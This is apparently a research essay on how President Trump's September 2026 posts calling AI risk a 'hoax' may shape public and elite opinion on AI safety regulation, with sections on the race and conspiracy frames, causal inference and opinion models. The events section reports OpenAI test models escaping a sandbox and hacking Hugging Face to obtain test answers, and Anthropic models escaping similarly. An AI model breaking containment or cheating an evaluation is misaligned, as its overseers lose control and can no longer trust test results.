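# How national leaders' dismissal of AI risk affects public and elite opinion on AI safety regulation

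## What the question is and what would count as an effect

People take their views of a new technology partly from political leaders. In September 2026 the heads of several large artificial intelligence (AI) companies asked for slower development and more government oversight, a few days after a researcher had resigned from one of those companies and publicly warned that AI could end human life. On 14 September US President Donald Trump called the danger a "HOAX" and spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Such statements from a head of government may change what voters think about rules for AI and what lawmakers are willing to do about them. This effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe what voters and lawmakers would have thought or done if Trump had said nothing.

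### Terms

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears of catastrophe into two kinds: people using very powerful AI as a weapon or to make biological or chemical weapons, and people losing control of the AI itself. Accidents well short of catastrophe count too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists serious economic disruption alongside misuse and loss of control. But worry about jobs is best kept separate, as is annoyance at the noise of data centres, the large computing halls on which AI runs. A poll question on whether AI is good or bad for society captures all of these at once. A voter could accept everything the president wrote about extinction and still dislike AI because of a data centre being built nearby.

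AI safety regulation means binding rules meant to reduce AI risk: tests before a company releases a system, duties to report incidents, outside audits, and legal liability for damage. Amodei's voluntary promise to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic does not count. It would become regulation only if governments required the same of Anthropic's competitors, as Amodei asks them to.

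Belief in AI risk and support for AI safety regulation often go together, but they are different opinions. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may still want companies to report security breaches, while someone who fears AI may oppose regulation because they are more afraid of China getting ahead. A leader's dismissal could change either opinion without changing the other.

Political scientists use "elites" to mean people whose public positions others follow, such as officeholders, party figures, executives, leading scientists and commentators. An elite cue is a signal of where a known person or party stands, which people may use in forming their own view. Few voters have time to study how companies test an AI system, but most know which politicians they trust. A leader cue is an elite cue from a head of government or party leader. The president's posts combined a leader cue with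 arguments, including the conspiracy frame, which presents AI warnings as a hoax or a coordinated deception, and the race frame, which presents regulation as a handicap in competition with another country, usually China. If opinion moved after the posts, it might have moved because of who was speaking or because of what he argued. The distinction matters because a cue works only on people who care where the speaker stands, whereas other people can repeat his argument and persuade those who don't.

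Cues also conflict, and a Republican voter who wanted guidance from the Republican side in September could find it for either the president's position or federal action on AI. ABC News reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the president's side on 14 September, in a phone call that Huang put on speaker during a podcast recording. Steve Bannon, whom *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) describes as a close ally of the president, had called for federal action.

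### Four possible effects

The most obvious possible effect is persuasion, in which the leader's supporters hear that AI risk is a hoax, believe it, and lose interest in regulation. People are easiest to persuade when they have no firm view, and many have no firm view on AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange reports, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The remaining half were unsure or gave no answer.

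Opponents of the leader may show backlash, meaning that their opinions move away from the position of a source they dislike. For example, a Democrat who had never thought about AI audits might come to favour them because Trump opposes them. But Democrats could also become more worried in the same week because of the news, without having paid any attention to the president, and a poll would show the same result in both cases.

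A dismissal might also raise salience, meaning how much attention and importance people give an issue. A leader who calls a fear a hoax has to repeat the fear, and some of the audience will not have heard it before. Higher salience can matter even if nobody changes sides, because a majority that wants regulation but never thinks about it puts little pressure on anyone. In September 2026, though, the president's posts had limited room to add attention. By 9 September, five days before the posts, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was already describing the odds of an AI catastrophe as a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. Lange reports that 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

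A leader's dismissal of AI risk can also change how other politicians act. A Republican senator who privately favours an audit law may drop it after the president calls such laws a conspiracy, for fear of a primary challenger. A Democrat may see a campaign issue and argue for regulation more loudly than they would from conviction alone. Politicians can shift in these ways without any voter changing their mind, and this may affect the law more than anything voters do, because legislators write the law. It can also influence voters. If Republican officeholders stop speaking for regulation, Republican voters stop receiving cues in its favour.

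These effects can occur together, and some can cancel out in a national average. Suppose 40% of a country's people support the president, 40% oppose him and 20% do neither. Before he gives a speech dismissing AI risk, 70% of supporters, 80% of opponents and 75% of the rest want AI safety regulation, so the national figure is 75%. The speech persuades some supporters, lowering their group's figure to 65%, and provokes some opponents, raising theirs to 85%. The national figure is still 75%, but the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between supporters of two parties on the same question, has doubled from 10 to 20. A law that could have passed with votes from both parties may now get votes from only one.

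### The events of 2026

The order in which things happened limits what anyone can infer about the president's influence.

- **16 July:** Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) had broken into part of its network. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that its own models were responsible.
- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within a decade.
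- **12 September:** Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes.
- **14 September:** The president published his posts.
- **3 November:** The United States held midterm elections, which fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of those in the Senate.

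The July incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, with their usual refusals turned down, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models they were, reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic made a similar one about escaped test models. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some of their evaluations.

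People can read the Hugging Face attack in two ways. Amodei grants that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that equally disobedient, more capable agents could have done catastrophic harm. A sceptic can accept the first point without the second. When an event is this open to interpretation, people have more reason to rely on someone they trust, so the attack is part of the background to any leader's dismissal of AI risk.

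Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. His post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million views two days after he resigned. Few statements about AI policy have spread so far in two days, although views are a loose measure of audience, since one person can account for several and many viewers will have been outside the United States.

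Critics of the AI companies say that such warnings are a way of promoting the product. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value because he left two months before his shares would have vested. Hubinger cannot make that argument, since he still works at Anthropic. His estimate is also narrower than the headlines suggested. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* records that he called the risk from existing models "low"; the 10% applies to systems that nobody has built yet. The figure is a personal judgement that no one has a method for checking. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) made this point too, but still urged members of Congress to take note. Ordinary voters cannot check the president's "hoax" claim either, so in those weeks the public mostly had to decide which side to believe.

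### Why cause is hard to establish

The effect of a leader's statement is the difference between what opinion became and what it would have been without the statement. Only the first can be observed. Coxon resigned six days before the president's posts, and Amodei's essay came two days after them. Microsoft published a code of conduct for keeping AI under human control on the same Monday as the posts. Comparing a poll from before that week with one from after it therefore measures the combined effect of all these events.

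In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share of Americans who saw AI's impact as negative was 36% in August and 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September. Those figures are consistent with three explanations: the dismissal failed, it provoked a backlash, or it worked rather well and the warnings would otherwise have pushed the share to, say, 43%.

"Had the leader not made it" is vague. Instead of calling AI risk a hoax, the president might have said nothing, said more mildly that the companies were exaggerating, or agreed with them. Even silence sends a signal when the whole industry is asking for regulation. How large the effect of the posts looks depends on which alternative they are compared with.

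Leaders also choose their words partly in response to opinion, so causation can run in the other direction. The president was answering the executives, and ABC News observed that AI had by then become a political liability. If a leader speaks out because supporters are getting nervous, concern will be rising around the time of the speech, and the speech will seem to have backfired. If a leader feels free to mock AI risk because supporters already don't care about it, their agreement afterwards will look like persuasion.

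Congress's failure to pass anything in the weeks after 14 September is not evidence that the president's posts deterred lawmakers. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, as Lange notes. On 15 September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) also described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington", which one day of presidential posts is unlikely to have created. Better evidence would be a lawmaker who withdrew support for a particular bill, or one who went quiet after years of speaking up.

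### Comparison groups, experiments and repeated polls

To get around these problems, researchers look for a comparison group of people who did not hear the statement but resemble those who did in every way that matters. Such people are hard to find outside a study, because Americans who missed the president's posts tend to pay little attention to politics, and they already differed from other Americans before he posted.

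In a survey experiment, researchers might show the president's statement to a random half of 2,000 people and a neutral text to the other half, the comparison group, then ask everyone the same question about AI safety regulation. Because the groups are random, they should be alike at the start apart from small chance differences, and any larger difference in their answers comes from the text. Survey experiments therefore support causal claims about leader cues more directly than any other kind of evidence.

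In a repeated poll, a new sample answers the same question every month or so. This tracks opinion in the real world, with the noise and counter-argument that experiments leave out, but there is no comparison group, and the results are less precise than people tend to assume. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin for the change between them is √(3² + 3²), or roughly 4 points, so the rise from 36% to 39% could be chance. The margins are wider within one party. If a third of the respondents were Republicans, or about 425 people, the margin for Republicans would be about 5 points in each poll and about 7 for the change. If the president had changed the minds of 5% of Republicans, two polls like these would probably not have detected it.

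Analysts sometimes use one party as the comparison group for the other, subtracting the change among Democrats from the change among Republicans. This removes any influence that affected both equally, which may include much of the effect of the Hugging Face attack. But it mixes persuasion with backlash. If Republican support for regulation falls by 2 points after a speech and Democratic support rises by 4, the subtraction gives a drop of 6 points without separating persuasion from backlash among Democrats. It also may not fully remove the effect of Coxon's warning, which may have alarmed one party more than the other.

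Experiments also have weaknesses. In one that began in late September 2026, many people in the control group would already have heard the president call AI risk a hoax, so the researchers would be measuring the effect of a reminder. Researchers also usually measure opinion within minutes, while a law may depend on what people think a year later. Finally, everyone in the treatment group reads the statement in full and without a rebuttal, whereas most people who came across the real posts probably did so in a news story that also mentioned what Amodei had written two days before.

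## What leaders have said about AI risk

President Trump's posts of 14 September 2026 combined two arguments. The first, that AI is a race, had been US policy since early 2025, and officials had set it out at length in a speech and a planning document. The second, which alleged a conspiracy, had started to spread among the president's allies shortly before he took it up.

### The race frame in 2025

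Vice President JD Vance gave an early and full version of the race frame on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, which he said had been the title of the conference a couple of years before (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance, 2025).

Vance thought AI could bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine, but only if innovators took risks, which he said heavy rules would deter. He also argued that rules burden small companies most. Under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, he said, small firms must pay endless compliance costs or risk massive fines, and some have blocked European users instead. He concluded that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would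 benefit the public or the company. People raise this worry about regulation in many industries, and it does not depend on AI being harmless.

US Vice President JD Vance summed up his position at the Paris summit by saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He was more careful near the end of his speech, saying that not all safety concerns "go out the window" but that "focus matters". The day before, he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said that AI, like such weapons, is dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool of liberty in the right ones. Without naming China, he warned of authoritarian regimes that steal AI and use it for military intelligence and surveillance. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

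Five months later the administration organised its AI policy around the race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race. The plan presents the race as important because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Time reported that Trump promised at the launch to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

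The plan directed federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. It also directed agencies that fund AI to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before funding projects there. This is milder than pre-emption, in which federal law or policy stops US states from making their own AI rules, and the plan said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. But a state legislator with a research university in the district would notice that an AI law could cost the state federal funding.

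In the same document, the White House acknowledged several serious risks from AI. It said that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It also warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it wanted government specialists to test for this together with AI companies. It even proposed a binding rule that research institutions with federal funding buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The government would enforce this rule instead of relying on voluntary promises. The rule would apply to laboratories rather than AI companies, but it was partly meant to reduce a danger that AI makes worse.

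Someone who sees AI development as a race between countries can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still conclude that America must build it first. The White House made a version of this argument, saying that because American models are ahead, their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have soon afterwards. By that reasoning, a country that slows down loses both its lead and its early warning of these dangers.

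The race argument is strongest for misuse, since an enemy with better AI is a threat whatever Americans do. It is weaker for loss of control, because a system that its makers cannot control may well harm their own country first. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar objection the weekend before Trump's posts, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asking for the government's help with international coordination, as ABC News reported. The argument also depends on rules causing long delays and on China not adopting similar ones. A duty to report incidents might take an AI company a few days of work, while a long test before every release could delay it by months, so the argument is weaker against some AI safety rules than others.

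### The posts of 14 September 2026

Trump resisted federal oversight of AI from the start of his second term. He revoked the previous administration's AI order and did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months later, according to ABC News. He had earlier expressed concern about the danger of AI himself, though, as Wilkins (2026) recalls in *Trump Handlers Cut Event*.

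On 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, President Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). His aides had reportedly been urging him to change course and announce some AI regulation in a prime-time address, according to *'Traitors beware'* (2026), an article from Raw Story, a site hostile to him. On 14 September, he published six posts rejecting the idea.

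Trump used "hoax" differently in different posts. In one, he applied it to AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad", which, read literally, includes cyberattacks and accidents. In another, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026), he applied it only to the claim that AI would take over the world. In a third, he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and described a fear of robots "marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

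The executives had warned of a different danger from marching robots. Dario Amodei of Anthropic worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Trump supporter could agree that marching robots are a fantasy without having heard any argument against Amodei's forecast.

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction like Evan Hubinger's 10%, and this is a serious doubt behind Trump's dismissal, although he did not spell it out. A government that wrote binding rules for every disaster that some experts think possible would write many bad ones. That is a reason to wait for better evidence, or to begin with inexpensive rules that would be useful even if the forecasts were wrong. But it does not make the forecasts a hoax, since a forecast can be speculative or mistaken without anyone having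 lied.

Trump alleged deception more directly when he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He did not list the conspirators, and the only executive he named in the post was Amodei, whom he accused of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Trump ended the post with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers".

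When Trump added data centres, he grouped researchers who fear extinction with residents who object to the centres' noise and electricity use. Many of those residents are his own voters. *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 63% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their area.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this to discredit the executives, but it conflicts with what Vance had argued in Paris. Vance suspected that big companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors, whereas Trump assumed that the rules would ruin them. If Trump is right, the executives' request is some evidence that they are sincere, since they are asking for something that would hurt them. A third possibility is that a company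 would like to be more careful but could not stay competitive unless its rivals had to be careful too.

Trump wrote that whoever wins AI, wins, which frames AI development as a race. He also wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China," which implies that people who want regulation are serving China, not just making a mistake. In a longer post, he supported this by claiming that Xi Jinping, China's president, had recently announced that his government would not get in AI's way. Stan points out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this.

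Chinese officials were voicing concern about AI at the time. The day before the posts, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article warning that AI endangered China's national security. RTL Today reports that he singled out American models for their hacking abilities and called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". His article contradicts Trump's portrayal of China as untroubled by AI, but it doesn't promise that China will slow down, so it doesn't ease the fear of losing the lead.

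Trump compared warnings about AI to those about climate change and to the investigations into his links with Russia, and called the AI scare "even wilder" than either. In another post he added Ukraine and his two impeachments. Basu notes that Trump's list of hoaxes also included the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and complaints about the cost of living. These comparisons offer no argument about AI, but supporters who have already rejected the Russia investigation can tell from them which side to take on a subject they may know little about. The comparisons are therefore the part of the posts closest to a pure leader cue.

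Trump's use of the word "hoax" seems at odds with his claim that AI does need a guardrail, namely a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and by taking credit for this he concedes that there was something to stop. According to ABC News, the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

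On a generous reading, he was arguing that existing powers are enough. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and people who do not think AI risk is a hoax can also hold that view. One advantage is that a president can act on a new danger faster than Congress can pass a law. But companies cannot plan around one person's judgement, and the next president may judge differently.

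Trump also argued on economic grounds, calling AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and complaining that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data centre sites the week before, though Stan notes that Trump cited no statement from the company about permits. The complaint is about building rules, which are separate from AI safety regulation, so a voter could want both faster permits for data centres and strict tests for the models that run in them.

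In later posts Trump called AI sceptics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and mentioned using the criminal and civil courts against "BAD" actors. On 16 September the Justice Department warned that anyone who acts publicly as an agent of a foreign power, for example by demonstrating, must register or face up to five years in prison. Hampton reports that the journalist Ken Klippenstein connected the warning to Trump's posts, but this was Klippenstein's inference. The department did not mention AI or data centres, and said it protected the right to express opinions publicly.

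### How the two frames differ

Suppose a senator proposes that AI companies must report serious incidents to a federal agency. A critic who uses the race frame will object that American companies would be filling in forms while Chinese companies kept working. The senator can respond by shortening the form or by asking the president to seek the same requirement in China. A critic who uses the conspiracy frame will object that the bill's backers are lying about their motives, and the senator cannot meet that objection by redrafting the bill.

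The same holds for new evidence. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, someone who believed in the race could conclude that AI was dangerous and that America needed the best defences first, while someone who believed in a conspiracy could suspect that the companies had exaggerated the attack to frighten people. To the believer in a conspiracy, each further warning looks like the work of another conspirator, and even a worse incident might not settle the matter.

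The frames overlap in practice. When Vance asked who benefits from safety rules, he was already questioning motives. But he asked about a commercial interest that an investigator could check, for instance by looking at which companies would find a proposed rule expensive. Executives do have such interests, and it is reasonable to ask about them. Trump, by contrast, portrayed the people who gave warnings as traitors as well as interested parties.

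### Sacks and Huang

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, began attacking the motives of people who warn about AI before the president did. Basu reports that Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. In the week before the posts, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

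If the motive is electoral, the warnings are a Democratic campaign tactic. If it is commercial, they are an attempt by companies that sell access to their models to hold off free alternatives. Funding for groups that warn about AI does not show that they are insincere, just as investment in AI companies does not show that people who dismiss the risk are insincere. Sacks had also signed the Action Plan of 2025, which included warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks, so his complaint about alarmism cannot have covered every kind of AI risk.

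Others had already described opponents of data centres as agents of China. In June 2026 Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence behind the opposition, alleging a network led by the Chinese Communist Party. The investor Kevin O'Leary had claimed that China was paying people to protest, but Hampton reports that O'Leary later admitted he had "no evidence". So a Republican who on 15 September believed in a plot may have got the idea from a podcast or a senator rather than the president.

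On 14 September, Trump phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, in front of thousands of executives, investors and company founders. According to Basu, Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". The two men agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

Huang had called the risks overblown before. He knows far more than most people about the hardware that AI needs, but he also sells it. ABC News reported that share prices slipped that morning because a slower build-out of AI could reduce demand for advanced chips. His opinion therefore matched his financial interest, whereas Amodei and Altman were asking for something that could cost their companies money, at least in the short run. Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also backed the president.

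### From the posts to the Accord

Within about two weeks of the posts, the administration began to act as though some guardrails might be useful. After Xi visited Washington later in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

On 29 September Trump hosted a meeting of technology executives that included Amodei, who had been called a "perfect little angel" two weeks earlier. The same day, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by the companies. In an executive order of that date, Trump also told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" without changing its legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

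Researchers usually use the word "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, the kind of system most extinction warnings are about, but under the order it covers all AI. If a pollster asks about rules for "super intelligence", some people will think of a chatbot and others of a machine that could take over the world, and their answers will not be comparable with answers to older questions about AI.

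Deadlines were added to the Accord in December. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Supporters of AI safety regulation ask for outside audits, among other measures, but no law requires these companies to have them. The administration had accepted part of what the companies were asking for in September, but still held that the government should not impose it.

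Trump's language about China changed too. In September he put "guardrails" in mocking quotation marks. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks.

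This change is fairly easy to reconcile with the race frame, because limits that bind both countries let each keep its place in the race. It is harder to reconcile with the conspiracy frame. If only China is happy about limits on AI, it is hard to see why an American president would negotiate them with China.

Even so, Trump does not appear to have withdrawn the hoax claim. At the end of the press session on 29 September, a reporter began to ask him about it, but staff moved the journalists out of the room before he answered. Wilkins treats this as an evasion but also writes that the event was already winding down. The Accord is not a retraction either, because Trump could still believe that an AI takeover is a hoax while wanting auditors to check that companies protect their systems from hackers.

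By October, Republican voters who followed the news closely had therefore received conflicting cues from the president. His posts implied that people who wanted limits on AI were traitors, but he had negotiated some limits himself in the Accord. Little change in Republican opinion between August and November would not show that the dismissal had no effect, because the Accord may have cancelled it out.

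### Burnham, Xi and other leaders

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

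Burnham's warning has not yet led to a British law. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but he indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His reason partly resembles the race frame, because a country that regulates alone may lose companies to countries that do not. By December, Trump had called the danger a hoax but had dates by which six companies had promised to hire auditors, while Burnham had called it urgent but was still looking for partners. A leader's words about AI risk are a poor guide to what the government will do, and voters who judge only by those words may misread both men.

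Few Americans would take a cue from Xi, but his statements can also affect American opinion because the race frame depends on what people believe China will do. According to China's account of the Shenzhen talks, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". If Americans believe this, they have less reason to fear that regulation would hand the lead to China. They have reason to be cautious, though, because the phrase comes from a diplomatic summary and does not commit China to any test or inspection.

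It is hard to find another head of government who has called AI risk a hoax. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump's posts with calls for guardrails from Europe and China. On the day Trump published them, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments and companies to act on what he called "unprecedented risks". Vance comes closest among senior figures, but he is a vice president, and in Paris he allowed for some concern about safety. Because Trump is the only clear case, and his supporters and opponents both feel unusually strongly about him, researchers cannot tell from the record alone how voters would respond to the same words from a less divisive leader.

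## Theories of how a leader's words change opinion

Political scientists have argued since at least the 1950s about how far voters follow leaders, and their theories differ on which Americans Trump's posts would have influenced. Some imply that the posts mainly affected Republicans who follow politics closely, and others that they mainly affected people who know little about AI rules, however interested those people are in politics.

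### Receiving, accepting and answering

The best-known theory is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, from the political scientist John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Its basic unit is the consideration, which Zaller defines in the chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* as any reason that might lead someone to decide a political issue one way or the other, such as "Trump says it's a hoax" or "my nephew lost his job to a chatbot". People receive considerations from the news and from each other, accept some of them, and answer survey questions based on whichever ones come to mind.

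Zaller's receive-accept-sample model rests on four assumptions, which Magazinnik quotes in full in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*. People who pay more attention to an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. They resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Considerations they have thought about recently come to mind faster. When a pollster asks a question, they average the considerations that come to mind. The second assumption implies that people who ignore politics will believe much of what they hear from either side, although they don't hear much.

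Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, gives the first two steps as a formula:

Pr(Change) = Pr(Reception) × Pr(Acceptance | Reception)

The last term is the chance that someone accepts a message once they have received it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, "change" means that someone who favoured an AI audit law on 13 September 2026 turns against it after the president calls AI risk a hoax.

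| Group | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it once received | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive supporters of the president | 0.9 | 0.4 | 36% |
| Inattentive supporters | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Inattentive opponents | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Attentive opponents | 0.9 | 0.02 | 2% |

Attentive supporters are no more willing to believe the president than inattentive ones, but they are three times as likely to change their opinion because more of them hear him. Attentive opponents hear him just as often but dismiss what he says. The 9% figure for inattentive opponents holds only if they don't notice who is speaking. That could happen if a colleague told them that "the AI thing is a hoax" without mentioning Trump. If they saw the post under his name, most would know what they thought of him. Their chance of accepting it might then be 5%, which would reduce their chance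 of changing their opinion to 1.5%.

In the chapter *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, Zaller describes a shift in the balance of a person's considerations, which makes one answer more likely than before, rather than a swap of one fixed opinion for another. Suppose a Republican has eight considerations about audits in mind, six for and two against, and answers a pollster from whichever comes up first. The chance of an answer in favour is 75%. If the president's posts add two considerations against, it falls to 6 in 10, or 60%. It may fall further in the first few days, because recent considerations come up more easily, and then partly recover. The same person could therefore tell one pollster in September that audits are pointless and another in November that they are a good idea, without a change of heart.

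### When elites agree and when they divide

If Democratic leaders had also called AI risk a hoax, the president's opponents would have had no partisan reason to reject the claim. If everyone had a 0.4 chance of accepting it, 36% of attentive people and 12% of inattentive people would change their minds, whichever party they supported, which is the mainstream effect. The polarisation effect occurs when the parties take opposite sides, as in the table, where supporters and opponents differ by 34 points among attentive people but only 3 among inattentive people.

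President Richard Nixon's televised announcement of wage and price controls in late summer 1971, a major departure from his own policy, is an unusually clear case of the mainstream effect. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that a Columbia University survey of political activists was already under way at the time. Support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, barely changed their views, and Gallup found a rise of about 10 points among the whole public over the following weeks. Inflation was close to 7%, which gave people a separate reason to want controls, but it had not jumped on the night of the speech. A bigger problem is that commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised the decision, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 45-point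 rise Nixon himself caused. Trump did not have such broad agreement behind him in September 2026.

Caughey (2013), in *Public Opinion*, shows that the Vietnam War was a mainstream issue in 1964, with support for the war higher among people who followed politics, and had become polarised by 1970. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of his own book, puts most weight on the change among liberals between 1964 and 1966. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. It would be odd for the two groups to move in opposite directions if liberals had simply been thinking the war through for themselves. More likely, the loud pro-war message reached both groups, while the new anti-war message reached only those paying close attention.

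A split in the president's party should also affect attentive people most. Suppose attentive Republicans have a 50% chance of hearing that Steve Bannon wants federal action on AI, inattentive ones have a 5% chance, and hearing it reverses the president's effect on 40% of those he had persuaded. The share of attentive supporters who change their minds then falls from 36% to 29%, while the share of inattentive supporters who do so stays at about 12%. (Zaller's treatment of competing messages is more elaborate.) A few dissenting Republicans with a modest audience could therefore protect support for regulation in the group most exposed to the president.

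Enns objects that this reasoning ignores the proportion of messages on each side. Suppose there are 20 messages on one side of an issue and 10 on the other, and that an attentive person receives 90% of them and an inattentive person 10%. The attentive person hears 18 and 9, and the inattentive person hears 2 and 1, so two-thirds of what each hears comes from the same side. If opinion depends on that proportion, both should change their minds at the same time and in the same direction when it shifts. Enns found this pattern in attitudes to Vietnam and to defence spending. His argument assumes that the balance of messages shifts in different news sources together, which he thinks it usually does. That assumption is weaker for AI in 2026, when a listener to David Sacks's podcast and a reader of Axios could have encountered very different mixtures of warning and dismissal.

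Zaller's model also did poorly in a test in Canada. The 1988 election there centered on a single issue, free trade with the United States, and researchers interviewed about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, found that attentive voters did receive more of the campaign's messages: 65% of the most aware third knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. But attentive voters were no better than others at bringing their opinion of the trade deal into line with their general leanings, although the model's central claim about acceptance is that they would be. One election cannot refute a general theory, but Dobrzynska and Blais object more seriously that the model's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and that because nobody has defined those terms precisely, a researcher can choose them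 afterwards to fit almost any result.

### Shortcut or loyalty

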